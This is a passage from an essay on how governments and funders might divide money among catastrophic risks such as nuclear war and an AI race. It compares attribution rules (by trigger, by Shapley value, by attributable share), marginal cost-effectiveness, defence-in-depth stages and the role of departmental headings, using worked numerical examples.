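In insurance, the choice of causal rule affects who pays. The British ruling on COVID-19 claims helped to decide who bore losses of more than £1 billion, because the policies tied payment to the cause. No similar rule ties a department's budget to how its risks rank in a risk register. A high score may help a minister argue for money, but the Treasury can refuse.

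The case of AI loss of control shows that a heading can determine which department lists a danger, but not that the danger received less money as a result.

The 2026 register offers a chance to test whether risk scores influence spending. The UK government raised the impact score for a failure of the water supply to 5, the highest level, after further analysis found much larger effects on essential services than expected. The change was almost entirely in the assessment, since the water system had not suddenly become more fragile. If spending on water resilience now grows faster than spending on similar risks whose scores stayed the same, the register probably has some influence.

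Most other changes to the register would make poor tests. For example, the new entry for "digital resilience failure" draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, which would have given organizations a reason to spend more on preventing outages even if the register hadn't changed.

Private funding can also depend on how risks are categorized, as when a large funder left the nuclear field in the episode Ord described. A funder that makes decisions by whole area can withdraw support from every link in a causal chain at once, including work that also reduces other risks. In this case, the funding was lost because the funder decided to leave the area, and no risk had been reclassified.

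### How forecasters would divide the money

The organizers of the 2022 forecasting tournament asked participants directly how they would allocate resources, both before and after the tournament. According to Hadshar, there were three questions:

- how to divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk;
- how to divide the time of 100 new researchers, all capable generalists;
- how to divide $50 billion for avoiding catastrophic risks in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on them.

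Superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share in all but one of the results. The exception was the superforecasters' answer to the $50 billion question after the tournament, which put nuclear risk first and AI second. In their other answers the superforecasters put AI first, even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe this century.

Hadshar suggests that they considered AI underfunded. The first two questions were about adding to existing efforts, and an extra $10,000 can achieve more against a neglected danger even if that danger is smaller. With the $50 billion, nothing was already funded, so the size of each danger mattered more. If so, they were allocating money by what it could still achieve.

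But the questions also concerned different kinds of risk. The $10,000 was for existential risk, and the superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The $50 billion was for catastrophic risk, where they ranked nuclear weapons first. They may have followed whichever ranking each question brought to mind. That explanation fits their final answers as well as Hadshar's does, but it doesn't explain why they put AI first on the $50 billion question before the tournament.

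The results show that a single ranking of catastrophes would have poorly predicted how these people wanted to spend money. They are weaker evidence that people can set rankings aside. To separate the two explanations, the organizers could have asked about an extra $10,000 for preventing catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. If AI still came first, neglect would be the more likely reason. Participants were also dividing imaginary money, so they gave up nothing by moving it away from a familiar cause.

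### Sharing out four points of risk

A funder who wants a budget based on causes needs shares that add up to the whole. In the war example, 1 of the 4 points would remain without the race and none without the arsenals. The Shapley value divides the 4 points among the factors. Each factor's share is the risk it adds when the factors are introduced one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

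| Order of arrival | Added by the arsenals | Added by the race |
|---|---|---|
| Arsenals, then race | 1 point | 3 points |
| Race, then arsenals | 4 points | 0 points |
| Average | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |

This avoids double counting and does not give all the shared risk to one side. It is probably the fairest of the rules if the aim is to share out credit or blame.

However, the result depends on how the compiler divides up the causes, so a nuclear agency could enlarge its budget by dividing its subject into more parts. Suppose the compiler lists the two countries' arsenals separately, and war requires both. There are now three factors and six possible orders. The race adds 3 points in the two orders where it comes last and nothing in the other four, so its value is 1 point. Each arsenal's value is 1.5 points. The arsenals' combined value has risen from 2.5 points to 3 and the race's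 has fallen from 1.5 to 1, although the danger is unchanged.

### What £100 million would prevent

A more basic problem with using any of these figures as a budget is that they don't measure how much risk a given sum would remove. Suppose £100 million spent on nuclear policy, such as better safeguards against false alarms, would remove a tenth of the whole risk, or 0.4 points. The same sum spent on diplomacy would have a 1 in 5 chance of ending the race, which adds 3 points, so it would remove 0.6 points on average. Diplomacy is the better buy, even though a table sorted by trigger shows the risk from AI as zero.

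The next table compares ways of dividing the £100 million, assuming that half the money buys half the effect. It allows for the small overlap when both programmes would have prevented the same war.

| Rule for dividing the money | Nuclear policy | Ending the race | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By trigger | £100m | £0 | 0.40 points |
| By Shapley value | £62.5m | £37.5m | 0.46 points |
| By attributable share (100% and 75%, scaled down to fit) | £57m | £43m | 0.47 points |
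| By whether each war would have happened without the race | £25m | £75m | 0.54 points |
| By what the money would prevent | £0 | £100m | 0.60 points |

The rules in the upper rows produce better budgets when they happen to give the race a larger share. If nuclear policy could instead remove a quarter of the whole risk for the same price, it would prevent a full point, and the trigger table would produce the best budget. The causes of war would be unchanged, so every attribution rule would still give the same shares.

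The funder most needs to know the chance that diplomacy would work. At 1 in 5, diplomacy is a better choice than nuclear policy, but below about 13% it would remove less than 0.4 points and nuclear policy would be better. None of the attribution rules gives that chance, because they describe only where the risk comes from.

In practice, the first few million pounds usually achieve more than the last few. Suppose the first £50 million spent on the race would remove 0.4 points and the next £50 million only 0.2, while for nuclear policy the figures are 0.3 and 0.1. Splitting £100 million equally would then remove nearly 0.7 points, more than spending it all on either programme. The funder should keep moving money to whichever programme would prevent more with the next pound, until that pound would prevent as much in one as in the other. Hadshar adds that if nothing can be done about a danger,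 its size is irrelevant to a budget.

Estimates of what money would prevent are mostly guesswork. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that two rivals would agree to slow down, and a funder who trusts such guesses may back whoever tells the most optimistic story. But dividing the money by trigger also relies on a guess, that a pound buys the same reduction for every point of risk listed. An explicit guess is better because others can challenge it.

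The attributable share can help limit such guesses because it sets an upper bound. A programme aimed only at the race can remove at most 3 points, since 1 point would remain even if the race ended tomorrow.

### Sorting by stage

Another possibility is to sort spending by the stage at which it acts. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg proposed three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The risk of extinction is then

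chance that it starts × chance that it becomes global × chance that it then kills everyone

Because the three are multiplied, halving any one of them halves the risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concluded that it is usually best to invest substantially in all three layers. The approach also accounts for risk factors, which are whatever weakens a layer. An AI race weakens prevention, and the slow damage to institutions that Kasirzadeh describes could weaken response.

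Sorting this way makes it easier to see measures that a list of causes tends to hide. Suppose one in four of the wars in the example would lead to worldwide famine, so the risk of famine is 1%. Food reserves that halved the chance of famine after a war would cut that risk by 0.5 percentage points. The diplomacy in the budget example would lower the risk of war from 4% to 3.4%, which would cut the risk of famine by 0.15 points, from 1% to 0.85%. The reserves would do more to prevent famine but nothing for the people killed in the war itself, so the choice depends on which deaths the funder wants to prevent.

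The British government already sorts some of its spending this way. It keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams for consequences that many emergencies share, "regardless of their cause". Willis and colleagues' table combines the two approaches, with a column for each danger and a row for each stage. For most purposes the combination is better than either approach alone, provided someone reads across the rows as well as down the columns.

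Stages also have unclear boundaries. Willis and colleagues list deflecting an asteroid both as a way to make an impact less likely and as a way to interrupt it. Vaccines could go under prevention or response, depending on whether people get them before or during an outbreak. Fixed budgets for each stage would have the same problem as fixed budgets for each cause, because a stage's share doesn't indicate what the next pound spent there would achieve.

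### What the headings are still good for

The strongest reason to keep sorting by cause is expertise. People who know how to inspect a missile site seldom know how to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and prevention in particular depends on such knowledge. Specialists also need colleagues who can spot their mistakes, and such colleagues are easier to find in a department devoted to one subject.

Headings also make it clear who is responsible for a danger and has to answer when the public or Parliament asks what the government is doing about it. If ten departments share a risk equally, each can assume that another is dealing with it. Jarvis's reply about AI at least showed which department to ask next.

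The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026) argues that nobody can deal with linked dangers in "isolated silos", yet it gives each danger its own section. That is a reasonable way to organize a publication, but it becomes a mistake when each danger also gets its own budget and nobody is free to move money between budgets.

A government could keep its headings and still avoid most of the harm. Each event would have one department in charge, as now, and that department would publish an estimate of how much each chronic risk contributes to it. The finance ministry would reserve part of the money for measures that reduce risk under several headings, and any department could bid for it by showing what a measure would prevent across all of them. For a war that begins with a false AI warning, the defence ministry would be in charge of the war, the science ministry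 would be responsible for the estimate of AI's contribution, and either could bid for the money to fix the warning system.
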